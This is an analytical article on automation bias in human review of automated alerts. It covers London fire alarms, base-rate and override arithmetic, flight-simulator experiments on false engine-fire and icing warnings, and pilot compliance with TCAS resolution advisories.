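# Automation bias in human review of automated alerts, and whether a human final decision protects accuracy

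## Automated alerts and the person who decides: terms and arithmetic

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated cue in place of one's own search for evidence. Psychologists first described it among pilots, and the same concern now applies to automated warnings in hospitals and control rooms. In most of these places, the machine only warns and a person decides what to do. Rules and laws often treat that human decision as the safeguard against a faulty warning. It can be, but it can also make matters worse, because the person may dismiss a correct warning.

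When a fire detector in an office block reacts to smoke, or to burnt toast, it signals a monitoring centre, which may alert the fire brigade. In 2025 automatic alarms accounted for 34% of the incidents London's fire crews attended, or 47,500 calls. Fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential buildings turned out to be fires, according to London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms*. Since October 2024 the brigade has not attended most non-residential alarms between 7am and 8.30pm unless a person rings to confirm a fire, so somebody on the premises has to go and look. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms policy* (2024) accepts smoke, a smell of burning or water moving through the sprinklers as confirmation, but several detectors sounding at once may not be enough. Crews still go without confirmation to hospitals, hotels, prisons and other buildings where people sleep, and after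 8.30pm they go to the rest as well.

From here on, *alert* means any automated signal that a danger is present or approaching, including alarms, warnings and advisories. The *reviewer* is the person who receives the alert and decides what to do, such as a caretaker checking for smoke, a pilot, a controller, a nurse or a doctor. A *false alarm* is an alert when there is no danger, and a *miss* is a danger that triggers no alert. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the danger is present. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that are true, which is under 1% for London's non-residential fire alarms. People often confuse it with the share of dangers that trigger an alert. The London figure doesn't measure how many fires the detectors miss, because a fire that no detector picks up isn't counted among the alarms.

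A reviewer *overrides* an alert by deciding not to do what it calls for. The override is *corrective* if the alert was wrong and *harmful* if it was right. A reviewer who may accept or override an alert before anything happens has the *final-decision right*. A *hard stop* removes that right because it blocks the action and the reviewer cannot lift the block alone.

The standard definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues as saying that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error, both of which experimenters have produced in flight simulators. A person makes a *commission error* by following a wrong alert or directive, and an *omission error* by overlooking a danger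 because the system did not flag it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* defines the bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. This newer definition fits someone who has the contrary evidence and sets it aside, while Mosier and Skitka's also covers someone who never looked, which matters a good deal when the system gives no alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports the bias in experts as well as novices.

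*Alert fatigue*, by contrast, is a weaker or slower response to alerts after many have been false or useless. The best-known examples come from hospital wards.

### Ten thousand cases

If 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous, the base rate is 1%. An alert that sounds in 95% of the dangerous cases and stays silent in 95% of the safe ones produces 95 true alerts, 5 misses and 495 false alarms (5% of the 9,900 safe cases). Most buyers would describe this device as 95% accurate, but only 95 of its 590 alerts are true, so its positive predictive value is 16% and about five in six alerts are false.

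We now add a reviewer who examines every alert, recognises 80% of the true ones and rejects 90% of the false ones, and whose mistakes are independent of the alert's. The reviewer rejects about 446 false alarms and leaves 50, but also rejects 19 of the 95 true alerts. Total errors fall from 500 to about 74, while the number of dangers nobody acts on rises from 5 to 24.

Real reviewers do not examine every alert. Suppose the same person accepts half the alerts without reading them, which is the plainest form of automation bias, or dismisses half without reading them, as someone worn down by false alarms might. In the table, a danger is missed if nobody acts on it, either because the system raised no alert or because the reviewer dismissed the alert. The figures are rounded.

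| Who decides | Missed dangers | False alarms acted on | Total errors | Corrective overrides | Harmful overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert alone | 5 | 495 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Reviewer reads every alert | 24 | 50 | 74 | 446 | 19 |
| Reviewer accepts half unread | 15 | 272 | 287 | 223 | 10 |
| Reviewer dismisses half unread | 62 | 25 | 87 | 470 | 57 |
| Reviewer dismisses everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 495 | 95 |

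The reviewer who dismisses half the alerts unread makes 87 total errors, close to the 74 made by the reviewer who reads them all, but misses 62 of the 100 dangers. The reviewer who accepts half unread makes far more total errors but misses fewer dangers than any other reviewer in the table. Switching the alert off would give the right answer in 9,900 of 10,000 cases, an accuracy of 99% compared with the alert's 95%. When danger is rare, accuracy mostly reflects the number of false alarms, so an accuracy figure is of little use without separate counts of misses and false alarms.

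Each corrective override removes one error and each harmful override adds one, so overrides raise accuracy only if the corrective ones outnumber the harmful ones. This test applies to every case that follows. All four reviewers in the table pass it, even the one who dismisses every alert, because at a positive predictive value of 16% almost any dismissal is likely to be right.

The same reviewer can fail the test with no loss of skill. If the base rate rises to 40% and the detector is unchanged, there are 3,800 true alerts and 300 false alarms, a positive predictive value of 93%. Relying on the alert alone still produces 500 errors. The reviewer, who recognises 80% of true alerts and rejects 90% of false ones, makes 270 corrective overrides and 760 harmful ones, which nearly doubles total errors to 990. For a reviewer of this ability, corrective and harmful overrides are equal at a positive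 predictive value of about 82%. Above that value, the reviewer makes the decisions less accurate, even by reading every alert conscientiously.

### The alert, the person and the pair

Discussions of automated alerts tend to conflate whether adding the alert improves on the person working alone with whether adding the person improves on the alert working alone. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) treats these questions separately, and their answers can differ.

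At the original base rate of 1%, a reviewer with the same skill who judges all 10,000 cases without an alert misses 20 dangers and raises 990 false alarms, for a total of 1,010 errors. The alert and reviewer together make 74 errors, fewer than either makes alone. However, they miss 24 dangers, compared with 5 for the alert alone and 20 for the reviewer alone, because both must flag a danger for it to be caught.

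There is a further catch in the fall from 500 errors to 74. Meyer and Kuchar work with signal detection theory, which pictures each case as giving off a reading. Dangerous cases read higher on average, the two spreads of readings overlap, and the alert sounds above some threshold. The *sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It measures how well a detector can tell danger from safety, wherever the threshold sits. If the readings follow two bell curves of equal width, the usual textbook assumption, the alert in the example has a d′ of about 3.3 and the reviewer about 2.1. Raise the alert's threshold until it gives only 50 false alarms, and it still catches about 76 dangers. That is the careful reviewer's result almost to the case, and nobody had to read 590 alerts to get it. So a drop in total errors is weak evidence that the reviewer has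 contributed any knowledge; the fairer comparison is with the alert at its best setting. (A reviewer with the same eye who was slower to dismiss would add something.)

How much could a person add at best? Meyer and Kuchar computed the ceiling for a person who gives a yes-or-no alert exactly the weight it deserves. Two partners with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3. Pair a person at 1 with an alert at 2 and the ceiling is 2.06, hardly more than the alert manages alone. With an alert at 0.5 it is 1.08, hardly more than the person alone. A fair approximation to their results is

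d′(pair) = √( d′(person)² + d′(alert)² − 0.3 × d′(person) × d′(alert) )

The gain is largest when the two sources are about equally good. When one is much better than the other, there is little to gain, and a person who trusts the weaker source too much can make the result worse than the stronger source alone.

These ceilings also assume that the person and the alert draw on independent information, given the true state of the world, which is often not the case. A nurse who checks a heart alarm by looking at the trace from the same loose electrode will tend to repeat the machine's mistake. Suppose that in half of the false alarms, whatever triggered the alert also misleads the careful reviewer. The reviewer then accepts 272 false alarms instead of 50, and total errors come to 296.

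Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how close people come to the ceiling. Sixty students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors, judging from the height of rectangles whether each came from a batch of intact or defective items, with a red or green light to help them. The experimenters set the students' sensitivity by varying the overlap between the two batches, and gave every student a less accurate light and a more accurate one in turn.

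| Person's d′ | Light's d′ | Best the pair could reach | What the pair reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Evenly matched pairs of student and light did better than either partner alone, but both uneven pairs did worse than their better partner alone. The weaker students with the strong light would have done better to follow it every time, but they kept second-guessing it, as their standards of evidence show. Someone who uses an alert well needs only slight evidence to conclude there is danger when the light is red, but strong evidence when it is green. The gap between these standards should widen as the light becomes more accurate. For these students, the gap should have been 3.9 standard deviations but was 2.0.

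This was a laboratory task with a base rate of 40%, no other tasks to do and feedback after every trial, so the sizes of the effects will not carry over to a cockpit. But their direction agrees with the older experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, in which people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones.

### Unequal costs

So far every error has counted the same, which is seldom how anyone feels about a missed fire and a wasted trip up the stairs. Let p be the probability of danger once the reviewer has taken everything into account. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, at the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, at the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × C(miss) is greater than (1 − p) × C(false alarm), that is, when

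p > C(false alarm) / ( C(false alarm) + C(miss) )

Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one in the same situation. Douer and Meyer gave their students one point for a correct answer and took away one for rejecting an intact item and two for passing a defective one. The cost of a false alarm was therefore 2 points (from +1 to −1) and the cost of a miss was 3 (from +1 to −2). Rejecting an item gave the higher expected score once the chance of a defect passed 2/5, or 40%.

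In the example with 10,000 cases, if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting on an alert is 50%. Only 16% of alerts are true, so a person who knew nothing else should ignore them all. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/11, about 9%, and it is right to act on an alert that nobody has time to examine. It is still right to dismiss the 465 alerts that the careful reviewer has examined and judged false, because only 19 of them, about 4%, are true. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 10, the weighted errors total 545 for someone who acts on every alert, about 290 for the careful reviewer, and 645 for the reviewer who dismisses half the alerts unread.

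If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 2%. Even the alerts that the careful reviewer judges false are then likely enough to be real that they warrant action, so letting the reviewer overrule them does harm. This reviewer breaks even when a miss is about 23 times as bad as a false alarm, because they make about 23 corrective overrides for every harmful one. For the reviewer who dismisses half the alerts unread, the break-even ratio is about 8. The override test still works when the two errors are unequally harmful, provided that the harmful overrides are multiplied by the harm of a miss and the corrective ones by the harm of a false alarm before they are compared.

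The London Fire Brigade's policy fits the same rule. If 1% of alarms are real, sending a crew to every alarm is worthwhile only if arriving late at a real fire does at least 99 times as much harm as a wasted journey. That may well not be true of an empty storeroom at noon, with staff nearby who can call the brigade. Where people are asleep, they can die if a crew arrives late, so the brigade sends one without waiting for anyone to confirm the fire.

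### When nothing sounds

The right to overrule alerts does not help a reviewer catch dangers that the system never flags. In the example there are 5 of these, and reading the 590 alerts more carefully would not reveal them. Finding them requires an unprompted search of the 9,410 cases without an alert. A reviewer with the skill assumed above would find 4 of the 5 and raise about 940 new false alarms. Few workplaces would pay for that search. Since 99.95% of the cases without an alert are in fact safe, it is usually sensible to leave them unchecked, but doing so is also how omission errors occur.

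Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called acting when an alert sounds *compliance* and assuming that all is well when it is silent *reliance*. A pilot with a carburettor ice warning light complies by dealing with the ice when the light comes on, and relies on the light by not checking for ice while it is off. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, while misses mainly reduce reliance.

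Moving the alert's threshold trades missed dangers against false alarms. If the designer in the example lowers the threshold until the alert catches 99 of the 100 dangers, false alarms climb from 495 to about 1,660, assuming the same bell curves as before. Reviewers then have more reason to trust the absence of an alert but much less reason to trust an alert, since fewer than 6% of alerts are true. Designers mostly choose a low threshold anyway. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach, in which designers set the threshold very low to miss hardly any critical events and accept that most alarms will be false. The drawback is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people respond more slowly or stop responding.

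In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe tested both settings on student pilots, who had to hold a cursor on target with a joystick while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. Out of every 80 aircraft, the alert with the neutral threshold missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. With the lower threshold it missed 4 and gave 16. Both versions made 20 errors, so they were equally accurate. The pilots complied less with the version prone to false alarms, but with it they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the joystick task. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that four false alarms for each miss was acceptable. This was a mild test, though, because more than half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course and 72% of the alerts at the lower threshold were true,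 compared with 16% in the example.

Evidence from driving is less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites some simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that often gave false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed as false alarms increased. In the paper's own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. One of the studies it cites found that false alarms had a benefit, because drivers who had stopped relying on the system were less affected when it missed a hazard, presumably because they had gone back to watching the road.

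## False engine-fire warnings and missed events in flight simulators

Airliners have a central display that shows text messages about faults, including engine fires. Pilots who see a fire message can check it against other instruments before acting. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA tested whether they do. Airline pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the display falsely reported an engine fire. While preparing the pilots for the flight, the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

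Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, according to the trade publication Aviation Today. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs. Many did not realize they had acted against this view. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who published the study in 1998, found that 67% remembered at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never shown. An investigator relying only on the pilots' accounts would have concluded that most had checked for other signs of fire before shutting the engine down.

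A pilot with no other information might reasonably shut down an engine on a modest chance of fire, because an airliner can fly on its remaining engines, while a fire can spread. But these pilots had other information available that would have reduced that chance to almost nothing. By their own answers, even the message alone didn't make a fire likely enough to justify a shutdown.

Some of the automated functions also failed during these flights without any message, and the pilots missed 55% of those failures. There was no group flying without automation, so it's hard to say how many of the failures a pilot on older instruments would have caught. (Pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, as Mosier and colleagues noticed when they went back over the results.)

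An earlier simulation, reported in *Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992), did compare two kinds of cockpit equipment. Crews had to deal with a damaged engine, using either a paper checklist or an electronic one that sensed the state of the aircraft. The automated equipment indicated one engine and the traditional instruments indicated the other, which was more badly damaged. Of the crews with the electronic checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper. Percentages this round can come from as few as four crews in each group, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

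### One hundred events, twelve of them failures

The pilot studies staged automation failures, so they did not measure how much automation helps when it works. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment that covered both situations. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, which took most of their attention. At the same time, they had to press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events in all.

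Half of the students watched the map and gauges unaided. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid gave the right instruction on 88 events and a wrong one on 6; for example, it might report that a gauge was in the red zone when it was not. It failed to announce the remaining 6 events. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so the students could use them to check the aid.

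On average, the aided students missed 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18 of them. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

| What the aid did | Events | Right with the aid alone | Right by students with the aid | Right by students without it |
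|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 0 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 0 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives the totals, the figures for the 88 ordinary events and the error counts; the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction. Compared with students who had no aid, students with the aid got about 11 more events right when it was correct, but about 6 fewer when it failed (a little over 2 when it was silent and almost 4 when it was wrong). Overall, they got 5 more events right.

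Readers of the published version could easily come away with the opposite impression. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, and in the abstract they stressed that the unaided students had done better. Aviation Today reported it in the same spirit, with error rates of 65% on wrong prompts and 41% on missing ones, compared with 3% for students without the aid. These figures are correct, but they describe only the 12 events on which the aid failed. The aided group's lead is over all 100. (In the discussion section of the NASA report, Skitka puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65%. Missing 2.44 out of 6 works out at 59%, which agrees with the 41% error rate. The 65% looks like the rate at which they followed wrong instructions.)

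Neither account compares the students with the aid alone. A machine that carried out the aid's instructions would have handled 88 of 100 events correctly, so a human final decision added only 0.67 of an event. That gain came from noticing 3.6 of the 6 events that the aid had not announced, not from overruling the aid. On the 94 events for which the aid gave instructions, the students handled about 85 correctly, compared with 88 for the machine. They avoided 2 wrong instructions but failed to carry out 5 right ones, whether because they doubted them, reacted too slowly or pressed the wrong button. If the machine had carried out every instruction and the students had only watched for unannounced events, they would together have handled about 91.6 events correctly, provided that the students kept watching as well as before.

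An aid that failed more often would at some point have stopped helping. Suppose that the students' error rates on each kind of event stay constant, and that half of the failures are silences and half are wrong instructions. Students with the aid are right on 94.4% of events when it works and 47.0% when it fails. Students without it are right on 81.6% and 98.6% of the same two sets of events. If f is the share of events on which the aid fails, having it is an advantage as long as

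(1 − f) × (94.4 − 81.6) > f × (98.6 − 47.0)

and the two sides are equal when f is about 20%. The same arithmetic shows where a human final decision starts to pay. Below a failure rate of about 11%, the aid alone beats the students who are using it. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, just inside the narrow range in which aid and student together do better than either alone.

These break-even points are rough. The unaided students' 98.6% is suspiciously high next to their 81.6% on other events of the same types. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. On unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even a wrong one, and when the aid reported a danger that did not exist, a student without the aid may have had nothing to do. Using the unaided group's overall score for every event raises the 20% figure to about 23%. People would probably also check more if the aid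 failed more often, which would raise it further.

The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed about two in three of the wrong ones. Excessive faith in the aid therefore does not explain the errors. Students who gave higher estimates of its failure rate made fewer errors of both kinds, but this may only be because those who caught the failures could count them. (At one point Skitka describes this correlation the wrong way round.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

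The aided students were also no better with the joystick than the unaided students, and they found the experiment just as difficult. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their 2010 review, concluded that people monitor automation too little when they have several tasks at once, because the manual tasks compete for their attention. They called this *complacency*. The word suggests laziness, although leaving the gauges to a device that announces 94% of events might be sensible if it freed attention for the joystick. The aided students' tracking did not improve, however, so it's difficult to defend their missed events on that basis.

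### Ice on the wing or on the tail

Nadine Sarter's icing experiments used professional pilots and a task in which the wrong response can stall the aircraft, whereas students pressing buttons lose only a point for a wrong answer. Ice can build up on the wing or the tailplane. Pilots recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tailplane stall by pulling back on the controls. They have little information for telling the two apart. In a survey of regional airline pilots, 93% of the 386 who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it, but they can't always see the tail, especially at night.

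*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes the survey and the experiment that followed. The experimenters divided 27 commercial pilots into three groups. One group had a *status display* that showed where the ice was, another had a *command display* that showed what to do about it, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of an iced aircraft. Eight approaches had ice on the wing, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The advice was right 70% of the time.

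Without an aid, the pilots stalled on 30% of approaches. With correct advice they stalled on 18%, and with wrong advice on 89%.

If these rates apply to all the approaches alike, advice that is right 70% of the time leads to stalls on about 39% of them, so the pilots would have been safer with no advice. The aid starts to do more harm than good once it is wrong about 17% of the time, which is close to the 20% in the student experiment. The tasks are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence, but both calculations show that advice has to be highly reliable to help people who follow most of the wrong advice they get. No group flew with a system that acted on its own advice, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the pilots did better than the system would have done alone.

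Sarter and Schroeder (2001) report that wrong advice did the most damage when it was given as a command and when the icing was of an unfamiliar kind. They recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggest that a command that is occasionally wrong could still be the better choice when a pilot is about to stall, because the pilot may have no time to turn a diagnosis into an action.

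Later experiments only partly support the finding that wrong advice does more harm when an aid tells people what to do than when it tells them what is wrong. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite a study of military-style command decisions in which wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended a specific decision, much as in the icing study. They then tested the idea on 56 engineering students supervising the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. Some students had no aid. The others had one of three: the first diagnosed each fault, the second also listed the repairs, and the third also carried them out once the student agreed. Manzey and colleagues expected the more automated aids to make students less careful, but they found similar levels of complacency and automation bias with all three.

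They also describe an earlier experiment that suggests the opposite. One group had an aid that would carry out its repairs unless they vetoed them, while another group had to make the repairs themselves. The first group spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses, but they also had a fixed period in which to decide on a veto, so the extra checking may simply reflect the extra time. The argument for status displays is plausible, but the results so far are mixed.

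### Not checking, discounting and not seeing

A person who has the means to detect a wrong instruction may still follow it for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. They may never check the other evidence. They may check it, see the contradiction and decide to believe the machine, which psychologists call *discounting*. Manzey and colleagues add that someone may also look at the right gauge without taking in the reading, much as a driver can look both ways and still pull out in front of a motorcycle.

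Their capsule simulator can help separate these because it hides its readings. To see the level in a tank or the flow through a valve, the student has to click on it, and the reading then stays visible for ten seconds. For most faults, checking a diagnosis takes two to four particular readings. The experimenters can therefore tell whether a student who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. If the student had, the clicks alone can't show whether the student discounted the readings or failed to see them.

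Most of the evidence suggests that people follow wrong automated advice because they don't check it. In two earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of them had not checked it properly. Only a minority of the participants who had opened all the information needed to check the diagnosis still followed it. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for instance in training, were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them.

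Skitka studied the same problem but removed the need to check the instruments. She asked 70 students to imagine hearing a bang and smelling smoke while flying a twin-engined airliner. The computer recommended shutting down engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students made this choice 18 times. Each time, they were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and whether the nearest airport was close or far away. If people tend to discount other evidence when a computer contradicts it, the students should have favoured the computer overall.

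The students averaged 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), so as a group they favored neither. They mostly went with whichever source was more reliable, however far away the airport was, and split about evenly when the two were equally reliable. Individuals leaned one way or the other, but their leanings cancelled out. Skitka concluded that the students in her simulator had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges, and that they would have weighed the readings sensibly if they had.

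A questionnaire is limited support for that conclusion. The students had no joystick to operate, and they knew exactly how reliable each source was, which no pilot does. The result shows that people can weigh a computer fairly against a gauge when they see the two together and are told how reliable each is. It doesn't show whether they do so in the air, and the icing pilots give some reason to doubt it. Those pilots could feel evidence against the wrong advice in the shaking of the airframe and controls, without having to look for it, yet they mostly followed the advice. They may have discounted the shaking, been unable to interpret it, or been too busy to notice it.

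The pilots who remembered signs of fire that never appeared are even harder to explain. They may have glanced at the instruments and seen what they expected, or they may equally have skipped the check and filled in the memory later, when asked why they had shut down the engine. A questionnaire can't distinguish between these explanations, and a record of where the pilots looked would help only partly, since people can look at a gauge without reading it.

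Another possible explanation, unrelated to computers, is that people under pressure prefer to act. In Skitka's simulator, a wrong instruction nearly always called for doing something when the gauges implied doing nothing, or something else. A false fire warning does the same. If people do prefer to act, a human colleague shouting "fire" might have had the same effect. In the questionnaire, both sources recommended shutting down an engine, so a preference for action could not favour either, and participants showed no preference for the computer. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the questionnaire also removed the need to check.

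Wrong advice does more harm than missing advice. Skitka's aided students handled 3.9 fewer of 6 events correctly than the unaided group when the aid gave wrong instructions, and 2.3 fewer when it gave none. A later fault-diagnosis experiment found a wider gap. When the aid stopped giving advice, participants took longer and became somewhat less accurate, but when it gave wrong advice, their accuracy fell much further. This is probably because people without advice still have to work out an answer and may well get it right, whereas people given a wrong answer have no reason to look for another. These results support designing an aid to withhold advice when its confidence is low. The argument is weaker for alert systems where people take silence to mean that all is well, because a missing alert gives them no reason to start working on the problem.

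### Students, pilots and staged failures

Skitka's figures come from undergraduates working for course credit after two five-minute practice runs, so professionals might do better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, ran parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots, but did not claim at that stage that one group's results would hold for the other. In the later pilot study, pilots missed 55% of unannounced failures, compared with 41% for the students. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but nothing suggests that experience protected the pilots. In a second experiment by Skitka, 144 students working alone or in pairs missed an average of 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. These results were somewhat better than those of the first experiment but broadly similar.

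The rarity of real failures is a bigger obstacle. An aid that failed on 12 events in 100 would not stay in use for long in an airliner. Real warnings fail far less often, so pilots have fewer chances to learn that they can be wrong, and Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing failures changes people's behaviour more than a long run of correct advice does. A pilot who has never met a false fire warning may therefore be even less likely to check one than a student who has already caught two of the aid's errors that afternoon. But when failures are rare, each unchecked warning is also much more likely to be true. By the arithmetic from the student experiment, an aid with a 1% failure rate would score 99 alone and about 94 with a student.

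That sum gives every event equal weight, but events in flight differ in importance. A pilot who catches the one false warning in a thousand may save a good engine when the aircraft needs it, which could be worth many slow responses to true warnings about minor faults. If a slow response is to a real fire, however, the harm could outweigh the benefit. The false-fire study can't show which effect is greater, because it tested pilots with a false warning, so none of them could have made a harmful override. If half of them had checked the other indicators and kept the engine running, that would have counted as a success for human judgement, but it would not have shown how many of the same pilots would have hesitated over a real fire.

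## Collision-avoidance orders that pilots may refuse

Large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It gives pilots orders on real flights, some vital and many needless, and ground radar records what each aircraft does next. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one order in every 6,567 flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year can expect one about every nine years.

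### From detection to order

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. Every second, the onboard unit queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, out to a nominal range of 14 nautical miles according to EUROCONTROL's *Overview of ACAS II* (2014). The replies give each aircraft's distance and altitude, and the unit uses the change in distance to estimate how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. The alerts depend mainly on this time rather than on the distance itself. The first alert is a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory* (RA). An RA orders the pilots to change or limit their vertical speed, usually by climbing, descending or levelling off, and never orders a turn.

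When both aircraft carry TCAS, their units coordinate over a data link so that if one orders a climb, the other orders a descent. The units then keep recalculating, and can strengthen an order, reverse it if the other aircraft does something unexpected, or weaken it to a level-off once there is enough height between the two aircraft.

Londner and Moss (2017) explain in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* that the system times its orders on the assumption that the pilot will begin to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerate up or down at 0.25g, a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. A climb order calls for 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, which an aircraft in level flight reaches in about 3 seconds at 0.25g. If the order comes 25 seconds before the closest approach, a pilot who starts after 5 seconds will have climbed about 460 feet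 by then, and one who starts after 10 seconds only about 335. If both crews start after 5 seconds, one climbing and the other descending, the aircraft gain about 920 feet of separation. They gain half of that if only one crew responds, and none if both climb.

### When a pilot may decline

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international rules. Pilots must follow the order at once, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to the guidance page *ACAS*. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO (2022) warns that this is particularly dangerous when both aircraft have TCAS, because the two orders are meant to complement each other. Once a pilot reports an order, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path. The pilot therefore has the final decision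 only when obeying would be dangerous, for instance close to the ground. US rules also let a crew decline if it has definitely seen the aircraft that caused the alert and can keep safely clear of it.

Pilots often have good reason to think an order is unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of orders came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, and 12% came during approaches to parallel runways. In Europe, most orders tell the pilot to level off, typically when the aircraft is climbing or descending fast towards its assigned altitude and another is flying 1,000 feet beyond that altitude. The pilot knows the aircraft is about to level off anyway, but TCAS bases its order on the current vertical speed.

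### Two readings of the same radar data

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, collected a year of radar recordings from the crowded airspace over the west and centre of the continent. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 first orders from these recordings, leaving out any that lasted less than 8 seconds because the pilot might not have had time to respond. They could not judge compliance with 144 orders that only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds, and three more told pilots to carry on as they were. That leaves 1,029 orders to climb, descend or level off.

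Michalski and Drozdowski judged responses to these orders in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the order with the speed the order called for. Method B compares it with the speed a pilot could have reached by then, allowing 5 seconds to react and 3 seconds of acceleration at 0.25g, with some tolerance for errors in the radar data.

| Response at 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
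|---|---|---|
| Followed | 388 (38%) | 561 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 318 (31%) |
| No response | no such category | 94 (9%) |
| Opposite direction | 348 (34%) | 10 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 46 (4%) |

(The study's own totals for Method B cover only 894 orders, because they leave out 135 shorter level-offs. Adding those back from its detailed figures, as the table does, leaves the percentages almost unchanged.)

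The two methods differ most over opposite responses because of level-offs, which account for 315 of the 348 opposite responses under Method A. A pilot climbing at 2,100 feet per minute who responds to a level-off order exactly as the designers assume changes nothing for 5 seconds and then spends 3 seconds slowing the climb. After those 8 seconds, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method B counts the order as followed, but Method A can count it as flown the wrong way because the aircraft should no longer be climbing. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed in the wrong direction after the order, which only one pilot in 759 did after a level-off order. Drozdowski and Michalski's 2020 article, written before Method B existed, stated that pilots increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it in about 40% of level-offs.

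Other publications repeated that early version. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the controllers' federation IFATCA joined the international pilots' association in calling the trend alarming and repeated that 34% had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported much the same figures. EUROCONTROL added Method B in February 2021, after experts questioned whether pilots could physically have met the 8-second test. Michalski and Drozdowski now suspect that Method A counts too many opposite responses, but they want recordings from the aircraft to settle the question.

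At 12 seconds, when a pilot who started on time has usually reached the required speed, the share of orders that pilots followed is nearly the same under both methods, 55% under Method A and 54% under Method B. The share of opposite responses still differs, at 17% under Method A and 1% under Method B.

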